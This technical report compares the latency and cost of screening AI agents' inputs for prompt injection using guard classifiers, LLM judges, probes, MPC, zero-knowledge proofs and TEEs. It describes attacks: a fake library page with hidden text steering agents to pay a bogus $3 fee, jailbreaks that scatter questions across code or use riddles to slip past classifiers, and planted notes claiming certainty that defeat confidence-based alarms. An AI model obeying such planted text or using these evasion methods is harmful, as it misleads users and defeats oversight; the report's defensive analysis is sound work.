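# Checking the inputs of AI agents with model judges, multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs: what each costs and whether it is fast enough for interactive use

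## What is being checked, against whom, and how fast must the check be?

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It receives a task from a user, calls a tool such as a web search or a payment service, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next call. This continues until the model treats the task as finished, which may take two steps or two hundred. Most of what the agent reads comes from sources other than its user, such as web pages, emails, tool results and messages from other agents. The model receives all of this as text alongside the user's instructions, and it cannot reliably tell which text it should obey. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this weakness by placing text in the agent's input to try to make it follow their instructions instead of the user's.

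Researchers have proposed three safeguards for these inputs. A second language model can screen them, secure multi-party computation can check them without anyone reading them, and zero-knowledge proofs can show that a check ran or that a claim about the data is true. These methods need very different amounts of resources, but they also protect against different people, so comparing those amounts is of little use without knowing what each check covers and whom it should stop.

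### A page that asked for three dollars

In 2026, the security company Zscaler documented a real attack in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. A website posed as the documentation of a Python library called requests-secure-v2. The attackers filled the page with keywords so that it would rank high when an agent searched for help with the library. They also placed text far off the left edge of the screen, where a person wouldn't see it but a program reading the page's code would. In that text, they told the agent that it could fix a certain error by buying a $3 licence key, which was fake. They repeated the offer in the page's metadata, with a payment link.

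Zscaler built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it on the page in a sandbox using 26 language models. With four of the models, the agent paid. It is unclear whether anyone lost money outside the sandbox. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but according to SC Media, none were for the small sum that the page requested. A Zscaler research director suggested to SC Media that attackers may keep the sums low to stay within the spending limits that users set for their agents. If so, a spending cap alone is a weak defence.

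Besides web pages, an agent's inputs can come from other parts of its own system. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) maps where data crosses from one part of an agent system to another. A planning agent copies its whole task context into a sub-agent's prompt, agents hand each other raw records or summaries, and shared memory stores keep values that later sessions read. Each crossing is a candidate for a check because it can carry planted text or private data.

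### Three safeguards

The simplest defence is to have another model read the page first. This model answers a yes-or-no question about the text, such as whether it contains instructions aimed at an agent, and the agent sees the page only if it passes. An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose model prompted to do this check. A *guard classifier* is a smaller model trained only to label inputs as safe or unsafe. Both read the full input, and the user has to trust the operator's claim that either of them ran.

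*Secure multi-party computation* (MPC) lets several parties compute a result from their combined data without any of them seeing all of it. A mail provider and a security firm could use it to run the firm's guard classifier over a customer's email without the firm seeing the email or the provider seeing the classifier. *Homomorphic encryption* serves a similar purpose with a single server, which computes on data it cannot read.

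A *zero-knowledge proof* is a short piece of data that a *prover* uses to convince a *verifier* that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Soundness* means that the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability. For an agent's inputs, the statement might be that a particular guard model, given a particular page, output "safe". To identify the model without revealing it, the prover first publishes a *commitment*, a value that fixes hidden data such as model weights so that nobody can change them later. A *predicate proof* proves a much simpler statement about hidden data, such as that an order is below a client's limit.

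A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a hardware alternative to both kinds of cryptography. It is an isolated area of a processor that can sign a statement of which code it ran. A TEE has much less overhead than MPC or a proof of a whole model run, but the user must trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine.

### Three adversaries

The people behind the fake library page are outsiders who control only some of the text the agent reads. Asking the agent whether anything is wrong does not help against them because, as Gopalakrishna points out, planted text can corrupt the agent's answer as well as its actions. A predicate proof gives some narrow protection, since a hijacked agent can falsely claim that an order is within the limit but cannot produce a valid proof of it. However, the proof does not detect the planted text, and most harmful instructions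 do not involve a number with a set limit.

The checker may also misuse what it reads. A screening service that reads every input sees everything the agent sees, which matters little for a public web page but a great deal for a mailbox or a medical record. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of an operator who secretly sells users' names and medical conditions to insurers. Data can leak even if the checker is honest, because, as Gopalakrishna notes, logs often store a second copy of the sensitive values.

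An operator may also skip the check, or run it on a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the first case, in which a developer advertises a safety filter but returns answers that never passed through it. The evidence for the second case comes from the wider market for language models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. It sent test prompts to 24 endpoints and compared the answers with the fingerprint of the advertised model, and 45.83% of the endpoints failed. On a medical exam benchmark, the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37% through the resellers and 83.82% through Google. The 24 endpoints belonged to only three services, picked partly for their popularity, and a failed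 fingerprint supports the suspicion of a swap without proving it. Still, an operator has a clear motive to save money on the check, and can do so easily when nobody sees it run.

Customers can test statistically for model swaps. The audit in *API-TAIL* (2026) scores 200 responses by how surprising each would be if the advertised model had written it, and counts the outliers. When a provider answered a tenth of requests with a substitute, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, for under 16 cents in API charges. It never detected the substitution in one of the other settings, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. Such an audit tests the provider's overall behavior and cannot establish that the advertised model handled a particular request. It also has almost no text to score when a guard replies with a single word.

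The table compares each safeguard against each adversary. In every row after the first, the same screening model reads the inputs, with a layer of protection around it.

| Safeguard | Outsider who plants text | Checker who would misuse what it reads | Operator who skips the check or swaps the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening model alone | Yes, as often as its verdicts are right | No, it reads everything | No |
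| Screening model under MPC | No better than the model alone | Yes, unless the parties collude | No, outsiders receive no proof |
| Screening model with a zero-knowledge proof | No better than the model alone | Not if the prover is the one to fear | Yes |
| Screening model in a TEE | No better than the model alone | Yes, if the hardware holds | Yes, if the hardware holds |

According to *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), which describes a proof system for language models, MPC and homomorphic encryption hide a prompt from the provider but give an auditor no guarantee that the claimed model ran, whereas a proof gives that guarantee but lets the provider read the prompt. Allen and colleagues mention hybrids in which several provers jointly make one proof and none of them holds the whole input. These hybrids both keep the prompt private and guarantee which model ran, but they have the overhead of both techniques.

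The first column deserves the most attention because it is where people most easily misread a proof. Wang calculates that a cheating provider could get a false proof accepted for a 32-layer model with a probability of about 3 in 10^37, but that figure covers only the arithmetic. If the guard reads the fake library page and wrongly answers "safe", an honest operator can prove, with the same near-certainty, that the guard answered "safe". Jin and colleagues warn against advertising a proof that a guardrail ran as a proof of safety. The guard in their experiment missed nearly half of the unsafe examples, and a malicious developer can study an open-source guard until they find phrasing it fails to catch. Gopalakrishna explains that when a check depends on judgment, cryptography can bind and record what went into the judgment and what came out, but it cannot make the judgment itself provable.

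Similarly, proving where data came from does not prove that it is true. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can show that the report came from the named website, but not that the report is correct.

### How long a user will wait

Interactive software is usually judged by three response-time limits that the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen published in his 1993 book *Usability Engineering*, drawing on Robert Miller's 1968 recommendations. *The Need for Speed in AI* (Nielsen, 2023) applies the same limits to AI tools. A response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, as if the user had caused it directly. Within 1 second, the user notices the delay but keeps their train of thought. At about 10 seconds, the user's attention drifts, and after that they have to recall what they were doing when the answer comes.

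Some evidence suggests the limits are too strict for chatbots. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* reports an experiment by Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov in which 240 people did office tasks with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to reply. The delay barely changed how they worked, and those who got two-second replies rated them less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did. This suggests that a single reply can take longer than 10 seconds, but the experiment did not test delays of minutes. The participants were also waiting for an answer, not for a security check that delayed it.

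For other tasks, nobody is waiting. In *Slow AI*, Nielsen (2025) compares agents that run for hours with the batch computing of the punch-card era, and reserves the word "turn-taking" for exchanges that take less than 10 seconds per turn, preferably less than one. A check that is too slow for a conversation could be acceptable in a two-hour agent job. "Interactive" therefore means here that a person is waiting and that all the checks in a task together add no more than about 10 seconds, with a target of 1 second.

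The time limit applies to all of an agent's checks together. An agent that reads 20 inputs one after another, and waits for a verdict on each, is delayed 20 times. To keep the total delay within 10 seconds, each check can take at most half a second. That limit falls to 50 milliseconds for a total of 1 second, and to 5 milliseconds for a total of a tenth of a second. Fifty milliseconds is also the top of the range of 10 to 50 milliseconds that Gopalakrishna allows for a tool call in a real-time loop. For a handoff between agents, which happens less often, Gopalakrishna allows 100 milliseconds to 1 second.

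Jin and colleagues measured roughly the relevant kind of check. A call to Llama Guard 3, a guard classifier with 8 billion parameters, took an average of 421 milliseconds through a commercial API, and 547 milliseconds when the agent ran inside a TEE. Users would not notice either delay in a single chat reply. Twenty checks in a row would take 8.4 and 10.9 seconds respectively, using up all the time allowed before the agent has done any work of its own.

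### A reference check and its price

To compare the methods, this report uses a *reference check* in which a guard model with 8 billion parameters reads 4,096 tokens (word fragments, about 3,000 English words in total, or one long web page) and answers yes or no. A task contains 20 such checks in sequence, since the agent chooses its next page only after reading the last one. A model of this type performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one check takes about 66 trillion operations. A modern graphics processor (GPU) completes them in a fraction of a second, but each operation takes far longer under MPC or inside a proof, so the size of the job becomes a problem.

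For prices, assume that a GPU rents for $2.50 an hour, or about 0.07 cents a second. The cost of a check is then

cost = GPU-seconds × $2.50 ÷ 3,600 + gigabytes moved × price per gigabyte

where GPU-seconds add up over all the machines involved. The second term is negligible for a plain guard, which receives a few kilobytes of text. It can dominate for MPC, whose parties exchange data throughout the computation.

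The time that the user waits follows a different sum:

delay = computing time + round trips × time per round trip + data moved ÷ bandwidth

If a network round trip takes 1 millisecond within a data centre and 50 milliseconds between regions, a protocol with 100 round trips has a network delay of 0.1 seconds when its parties share a data centre and 5 seconds when they are in different regions. Over 20 checks, the delay adds up to 2 seconds in the first case and 100 seconds in the second. Parties who distrust each other may well prefer not to share a data centre, so the longer delay is not a rare case.

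A check's cost doesn't determine its delay. A check that occupied one GPU for a full minute would cost about 4 cents, or 83 cents for the whole task. A bank might gladly pay that on a large transfer, but the user would wait 20 minutes. Ten GPUs that shared the work perfectly would cut the wait to 2 minutes at the same total cost.

Readers of published figures most often go wrong by confusing *latency*, how long one request waits, with *throughput*, how many requests a machine completes in a given time. Suppose a server collects 50 pages from 50 users and returns all the verdicts after one second. Its throughput is 50 checks a second, so the average of 20 milliseconds per check is the right figure for calculating the bill. But each user waits a full second, and an agent with 20 pages to read waits 20 seconds, because it must read each page before submitting the next. Cryptographers often report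 the average as "amortised" time. For one proof system, Gopalakrishna reports 3.9 milliseconds to verify a single proof, which is how long a user with one proof waits, and 0.47 milliseconds per proof in a large batch.

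## What does it cost to have a model screen each input?

The delay of a screening model has three parts. First, the request travels to a server and waits in a queue. The model then processes all the input tokens together, which lets a GPU get through thousands of them in a fraction of a second. Finally, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through all the model's weights. A one-word answer such as "safe" is therefore finished almost at once, while an answer that includes an explanation may run to several hundred tokens.

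### A probe on the agent's own activations

The cheapest design needs no second model. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A *linear probe* is a tiny classifier that takes the activations from one layer, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_d w_d

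where the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights and d is the length of the list. If the score passes a threshold, the probe flags the input and the system stops the agent before it replies. The agent's model has to compute the activations anyway to read the page, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition per number.

On Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, a probe takes about 7,170 operations. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, measured the added delay at 0.055 milliseconds. Llama Guard 4, a guard classifier with 12 billion parameters, took 381 milliseconds in the same test. They also timed complete runs of an agent built on a larger model, which took 6.031 seconds without a guard, practically the same with a probe, and 6.412 seconds with Llama Guard. A third defence, a set of "firewalls" in which language models filter what enters and leaves the agent, added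 2.82 seconds per query.

These timings should carry over to prompt injection, but the accuracy figures may not, because the attacks in the test came from users rather than web pages. An agent held an insurance customer's records, and users tried to talk it into disclosing details they had no right to see. On single prompts, the probe caught every attack and raised no false alarms. Llama Guard also caught every attack but flagged 76% of the harmless prompts. The firewalls let only 2.5% of attack conversations through, but they removed so much information that the agent could no longer complete any legitimate task. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on the same kind of attack used in the test.

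Only whoever runs the agent's model can read its activations, so a customer who uses a closed model through an API cannot add a probe. Fine-tuning the model can also make a probe less accurate. When Das and Fioretto moved probes from Qwen 2.5 7B to its instruction-tuned version, accuracy fell at most layers. Each probe also detects only a narrow range of attacks. One trained on general jailbreaks never got above 65% accuracy on the insurance prompts, so an operator who worries about several kinds of attack needs several probes. A hundred of them would still add only about 5 milliseconds.

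### A small model trained to label inputs

Unlike a probe, a guard classifier has to read the input separately from the agent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *BrowseSafe++*, a project led by the AI search company Perplexity. They collected 38,675 web pages with planted instructions, most of them found on live websites, and paired each page with an otherwise identical copy without the injection. They used part of this collection to train a guard with 0.8 billion parameters, a tenth of the size of the guard in the reference check.

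The guard splits a page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, scores each window, and uses the highest score as the page's score. An injection therefore counts the same wherever it is on the page, but longer pages have more windows and take longer to score. Scoring took an average of 213 milliseconds for a page's raw HTML and 81 milliseconds for the same page converted to Markdown, a plain-text format. But converting pages to Markdown raised the share of clean pages that the guard wrongly flagged from 1.35% to 7.40%. Screening 1,000 pages cost about 18 cents on a rented GPU.

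On 18,350 test pages, this guard correctly classified 98.3% of the HTML pages and about 93% of the Markdown ones. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, GPT-6 Astra, got 91% of each right. The guard had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection, but the result still suggests that training matters more than size for this task. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of the reference guard's size, caught only about a tenth of the attacked HTML pages when given only a prompt. The reference check therefore makes sense only with a model trained for the task.

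Shortening the input has a limited effect on a guard's speed. Das and Fioretto put Llama Guard's work at 2.67 trillion operations per check, equivalent to roughly 110 tokens of input for a model with 12 billion parameters. A modern GPU can do that much arithmetic in about 10 milliseconds. Most of the check's 381 milliseconds must have gone to other work, for example starting the model and writing out the verdict.

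### A general model with a prompt

An LLM judge needs no training, only a prompt, but it is far slower than a small guard classifier. In *CAITLYN*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran one of each on four sets of attacks and a shared pool of harmless texts. Both detectors received only the text, with no agent involved, and neither flagged a harmless text.

| Test set | Attacks the judge caught | Judge's mean time | Judge's mean price | Attacks the small classifier caught | Classifier's mean time |
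|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 100% | 3.72 s | 0.068 cents | 96.0% | 0.07 s |
| ASPI | 76.3% | 4.03 s | 0.069 cents | 29.0% | 0.05 s |
| AgentDefense | 63.2% | 4.44 s | 0.076 cents | 45.2% | 0.06 s |
| SafeClawBench | 50.0% | 5.02 s | 0.083 cents | 14.6% | 0.06 s |

AgentDojo is the closest of these to the fake library page, because its attacks arrive in tool results. In ASPI the attacker's goal is in the user's reply to a question from the agent, and in SafeClawBench it is in the user's own prompt. On AgentDojo the judge caught 4 percentage points more than the classifier and took about 50 times as long. The judge's advantage in attacks caught was much larger on the other sets.

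When Liang and colleagues added four worked examples to the judge's instructions, the mean time rose to between 4.7 and 6.8 seconds, and detection on SafeClawBench fell from 50% to 40%. Shortening the judge's answer did help. Their own system, CAITLYN, first runs a set of fixed rules and then sends two judge calls at once, each limited to a one-word verdict and a confidence score. The instructions come first and never change, so the provider can reuse its earlier work on them. CAITLYN took 2.1 to 2.5 seconds per input, cost about half as much as the plain judge, and raised false alarms on 2.8% of harmless texts.

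These times depend heavily on how busy the provider is. In another run, the same CAITLYN configuration took 5.17 seconds. Times also depend on the model. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports median times for five judges given the same prompt, from 1.5 seconds for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to 9.2 seconds for DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4 was also less accurate, at 87% against 92% for GPT-4o.

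Screening costs much more when a leading model reads whole web pages. Chen and colleagues found that the strongest general models cost between $18.95 and $180.61 per 1,000 pages, 100 to 1,000 times the price of their small guard. The judges also had to explain every verdict. At those rates, screening a 20-page task would cost between 38 cents and $3.61. The upper figure is more than the attacker tried to steal with the fake library page.

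The expensive models still raised false alarms. GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the attacks but flagged about 14% of the clean HTML pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% of those pages, but it caught about 80% of the attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify between a quarter and a third of all pages, including 18% of the clean HTML ones, so an operator would have to decide whether to treat a refusal as a warning.

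False alarms are part of the cost because each one can block a page that the user needs. When Chen and colleagues put their guard in front of an agent, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. The problem grows with the number of inputs. If a guard wrongly flags a fraction f of clean pages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 pages is

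1 − (1 − f)²⁰

That gives 24% for the small guard on HTML, 79% for the same guard on Markdown and 95% for GPT-6 Astra. Errors on real pages are probably less independent than this calculation assumes. The clean pages in the benchmark may also be harder than average, because they are all copies of pages that had contained an injection. But a false-alarm rate that looks tolerable for one page can make a 20-page task fail more often than it succeeds.

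### Escalating only the doubtful inputs

A *cascade* tries to get most of a judge's accuracy for less money. A cheap first stage reads every input and passes only the suspicious or doubtful ones to an expensive second stage. If the first stage costs c₁ per input, the second costs c₂, and a fraction p of inputs goes on to the second, then

expected cost = c₁ + p × c₂

The cascade is cheaper than sending everything to the second stage as long as c₁ is less than (1 − p) × c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs per input of the two stages and p is the share of inputs that reach the second. If the second stage sees only what the first has flagged, it never checks the attacks that the first misses, so the operator has to set the first stage's threshold low and accept that many harmless inputs will be sent on.

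Anthropic's classifiers show how much this can save. They guard against jailbreaks, in which users try to get dangerous information out of a model, for instance about chemical weapons. Jailbreaks differ from prompt injection, but the cost of screening is calculated the same way. The first version, from January 2025, had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version added 23% to the computing cost and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Attackers could get past it by scattering a harmful question across pieces of computer code, or by having the model reply in riddles that looked harmless to the response classifier, which could not see the question.

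To close the gap, Anthropic built a classifier that reads the response together with the prompt. This cost about 50% more than the old pair, so the next step was a cascade. Its first stage cost about a third as much as its second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Taking the cost of the second stage as 1, the formula gives

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

and the first stage accounts for 77% of the total, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Together with a newer and more efficient second-stage model, the cascade made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the single classifier. The newer model alone would have made it 3 times cheaper.

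Because the first stage now used most of the compute, Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe. This brings c₁ close to zero, so the total is little more than p × c₂. Anthropic also added a probe to the second stage, where it works alongside the separate classifier. The finished system of January 2026 uses one fortieth as much compute as the single classifier, and in a trial on real traffic it flagged 0.05% of conversations. Given the original 23%, these ratios imply an overhead of roughly 35% for the single classifier, 6% for the first cascade and just under 1% for the final system. These percentages are approximate because the systems did not all guard the same model.

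The same formula gives the user's average wait when times replace prices. Suppose a guard takes 0.2 seconds and a judge 4 seconds, and the guard escalates 10% of inputs. The average delay is 0.2 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.6 seconds per input, or 12 seconds for 20 inputs, compared with 80 seconds if the judge read them all. To keep the average within the limit of half a second per check, the guard could escalate at most 7.5% of inputs. The average is a useful measure for a long task, in which quick and slow checks even out. In a single exchange, a user whose input is escalated waits 4.2 seconds, slightly longer than the 4 seconds the judge would take alone.

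SCOUT, built by Zhang and colleagues, lets the operator choose the trade-off. It has a pool of small detectors and one judge, GPT-4o. For each new input, it looks up similar examples in a store of 400 for which each detector's past results are known. A model with 4 billion parameters then predicts which detectors will be right and how long each will take. The detectors predicted to be right run in parallel and vote, and if they disagree too much, the judge decides. Because SCOUT predicts its own running time, the operator can set a time budget and get the strictest setting that fits.

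On 450 test inputs, 255 of them attacks, SCOUT did better than the judge alone on both speed and detection, though not on false alarms. The settings differ in how much agreement SCOUT demands before it does without the judge:

| Setting | Mean time per input | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads everything | 1.46 s | 11.8% | 2.1% |
| SCOUT, high agreement | 0.88 s | 6.3% | 7.2% |
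| SCOUT, medium agreement | 0.49 s | 7.5% | 12.8% |
| SCOUT, low agreement | 0.19 s | 10.6% | 20.5% |

The reported times understate how long a single user would wait, because they mix latency with throughput. They include only 25 milliseconds for the 4-billion-parameter predictor, which Zhang and colleagues note is an average share of a batch. The predictor writes about 110 tokens per detector. For each token, the GPU has to read about 8 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes around 4 milliseconds on the type they used, so a single user would wait at least 0.4 seconds for the predictor alone. With that correction, the medium setting takes about 0.9 seconds per input, so 20 checks would take about 18 seconds instead of fitting into 10 as the reported times suggest. The high setting also loses most of its speed advantage over the judge. The predicted budgets were within 2.5% of the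 real time on SCOUT's own test set, but up to 29% too low on unfamiliar data.

### Screening while the agent works

The agent can also read the page while the check runs, as long as the system holds back the agent's next action, and any text meant for the user, until the verdict arrives. If the agent needs time A for a step and the check needs time C, the total is A + C when they run in sequence and the longer of the two when they run in parallel. Running them in parallel therefore saves the shorter of the two times.

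Running a guard while the agent works can remove the delay altogether. In the runs that Das and Fioretto timed, the guarded agent took 0.381 seconds longer than the unguarded one, which is exactly the time Llama Guard took, as expected if the guard and the agent ran in sequence. If the agent had been busy for several seconds, the guard could have run in that time without adding any delay. A slow judge would still add some. If each step takes the agent 2 seconds and the judge 4, the user waits an extra 2 seconds per step when they run at the same time, or 40 seconds over 20 steps, compared with 80 when they run in sequence.

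Parallel screening doesn't make the check cheaper, and whenever the check flags a page, the operator has also paid for a step that the agent must discard. The operator must also decide what happens if the verdict comes late. By default, CAITLYN lets the text through when a check fails or times out, which keeps the agent responsive but gives an attacker a reason to slow the check down.

### The reference check, once and twenty times

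None of these studies timed the reference check itself, but its time and cost can be estimated from its 66 trillion operations. A current data-centre GPU such as Nvidia's H100 can perform nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second at its theoretical peak, and a well-run server might sustain 40% of that, or about 400 trillion. Reading the input then takes about 66 ÷ 400 = 0.16 seconds. Writing a one-word answer adds a few milliseconds and handling the request adds some more, for a total of roughly 0.2 seconds. At $2.50 an hour for the GPU, one check costs about 0.014 cents.

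The table compares this estimate with those for the other designs. The cascade row uses the example above, in which the reference guard sends 10% of inputs to a judge that takes 4 seconds and costs 0.08 cents.

| Design | One check | 20 checks in sequence | Price of 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (Das and Fioretto) | 0.06 ms | about 1 ms | close to nothing |
| Guard with 0.8 billion parameters (Chen and colleagues) | 0.08–0.21 s | 1.6–4.3 s | 0.36 cents |
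| Reference check (estimate) | 0.2 s | 4 s | 0.28 cents |
| Reference guard, then judge (example) | 0.6 s on average | 12 s | 0.44 cents |
| Prompted judge (Liang and colleagues) | 3.7–5.0 s | 74–100 s | 1.4–1.7 cents |

The rows are not all based on the same text. The small guard processed whole web pages of varying length on a different GPU, so its higher price does not mean that a model ten times its size is cheaper to run.

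Twenty reference checks thus fit within the 10-second limit even if the agent waits for each one. This estimate assumes that the guard runs close to the agent. Through a commercial API, at the speed Jin and colleagues measured, the checks take about twice as long, which is only just within the limit. The estimate also assumes that the GPU is kept busy. One GPU can perform about 18,000 such checks an hour, but an operator who needs only 1,000 still pays the full $2.50, or 0.25 cents per check.

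The reference guard cannot meet the stricter target of 50 milliseconds per check on one GPU. A guard with a tenth of the parameters could meet it if the server keeps its fixed overheads low, since the arithmetic would take about 16 milliseconds. Alternatively, the operator could split the page into eight windows and give each to a separate GPU. This would cut the reading time to about 20 milliseconds at nearly the same price, but each copy of the guard would judge its window without access to the rest of the page.

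## How much does a model's verdict on an input guarantee?

Twenty reference checks take about 4 seconds and cost about 0.3 cents, but any of the 20 verdicts can be wrong. A guard's accuracy is measured on a chosen set of texts. Unlike the soundness of a zero-knowledge proof, a detection rate of 95% holds only for the attacks in the test and others like them. A guard classifier normally gives the same page the same verdict every time, so an attacker who finds one text that passes can keep using it, rather than having a 5% chance of success on each attempt.

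More testing cannot turn the rate into a guarantee, because language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data. A language model, however, only predicts the next token from all the text before it. David C thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and warns against products whose makers claim to "stop" it.

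### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A detector's published score often comes from text that resembles its training data. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 small detectors on the tool results that an agent reads. These results came from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both benchmarks include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model, so every result was certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, ran the same calls again and labelled every result that changed as an attack.

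For comparison, Liu also used BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code with inserted instructions. The table gives the share of attacks that some of the detectors caught when Liu set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless inputs. The last two rows show general models that also saw the user's request.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
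| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but 13th of 15 on AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs, which had the same form as the attacks in Liu's test but did not include them. Training on an attack's wording did not help when the attack came in a new form. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, all as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the tool results with those instructions and 55.8% of the results with the other nine. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions, did best on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no overlap between them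 and its training data. Operators therefore learn little from a guard's score unless it was measured on their own tool results.

The two judges had to decide whether a tool result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. On the agent benchmarks, they beat most of the small detectors but not the best ones. Liu used only one prompt, so it is unclear how much seeing the request helped the judges. Sheltron, a detector with 68 million parameters, did worse when it was given the request. Its detection rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and at its default threshold the share of harmless τ-bench results it flagged rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's developers do not document this use, and the model may never have been trained to use a request.

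A judge's verdict also covers only the question in its prompt. Liu's prompt was about actions. On BIPIA, the Qwen judge caught 61% to 69% of the attacks involving code but only 1% of those meant to change how the model answered the user's own question.

Liu set each threshold on the same harmless inputs used in the test, which makes the detectors look better than they are. Liu also treats the detection rates as upper bounds, because defences do worse against attackers who adapt to them.

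### What small error rates add up to

If the errors are independent, a guard that wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs interrupts about 18% of harmless tasks with 20 inputs. This follows from the same formula as for 20 web pages, 1 − (1 − f)²⁰, with f as the false-alarm rate per input. To interrupt only 1% of these tasks, the guard could flag at most about 1 in 2,000 harmless inputs.

Liu's data allow a rough check of the independence assumption. The AgentDojo tasks averaged 3.5 tool results each, and two detectors, PIGuard and ProtectAI v2, flagged about 30% of the harmless results at their default thresholds. One of the results PIGuard flagged was the message "Password updated." The formula predicts that each detector would block 71% of tasks. ProtectAI v2 blocked 69% and PIGuard 60%, so the formula overestimates somewhat, partly because tasks differ in length and false alarms cluster in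 some of them.

Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo results, but its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 0.9%. When an event doesn't occur in n trials, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. A rate of 0.9% would interrupt 16% of tasks with 20 checks. The same detector flagged 0.7% of the 1,533 harmless results on τ-bench.

False alarms are also more common for some users than for others. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a detector that had an F1 score above 0.98 on held-out data but still flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three types of detector, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of these prompts. The best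 type still flagged 23% on average. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to be difficult, so most users would see fewer false alarms, but a security engineer might not.

The same rates look different to whoever has to deal with the alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, and that a guard catches 82% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless inputs, as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo at Liu's threshold. It catches 82 attacks, misses 18 and raises 99 false alarms, so fewer than half of its alarms are real. In general, if π is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

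share of alarms that are real = πd ÷ (πd + (1 − π)f)

With only 10 attacks in 10,000 inputs, this share falls to about 8%, although the guard is exactly as good as before.

Test sets hide this effect because they contain far more attacks than real traffic probably does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined 11 evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. Their own detectors look for hijacked agents in records of finished sessions, not in inputs, but the same arithmetic applies to both. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, so it would rank a random attack above a random harmless session 87.9% of the time. When 2% of sessions were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

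An operator can tolerate many false alarms if each one only drops a page that the agent can replace. But if each one stops the task and calls a person, that person will soon start dismissing them without checking.

### Does a hijacked classifier look unsure?

The guard also reads the attacker's text, and the attacker can write it to manipulate the guard instead of the agent. Many classifiers return a probability for each label, so a manipulated answer might be detectable if it looks less certain than a normal one. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*. They had three language models, gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, sort news articles by topic, and added notes that named a wrong topic.

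Hijacked answers usually had lower confidence than normal ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, but an alarm based on confidence still missed 36% to 73% of the hijacks that used a plain note. Yao and colleagues built the alarm to go off when an answer's top probability fell below a cutoff, which they chose so that about 5% of clean articles would trigger it. The top probability was close to 1 for most clean articles, so the cutoff had to be low, between 0.62 and 0.72 in the first run, and the alarm missed any hijacked answer above it.

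When the note also included a claim that its label was certain, the alarm missed 95% to 100% of the hijacks. The claim also raised the note's success rate from 23–65% of articles to 99–100%. The attacker could write the note without access to the model. A model's confidence is part of its output, so planted text can change it along with the label.

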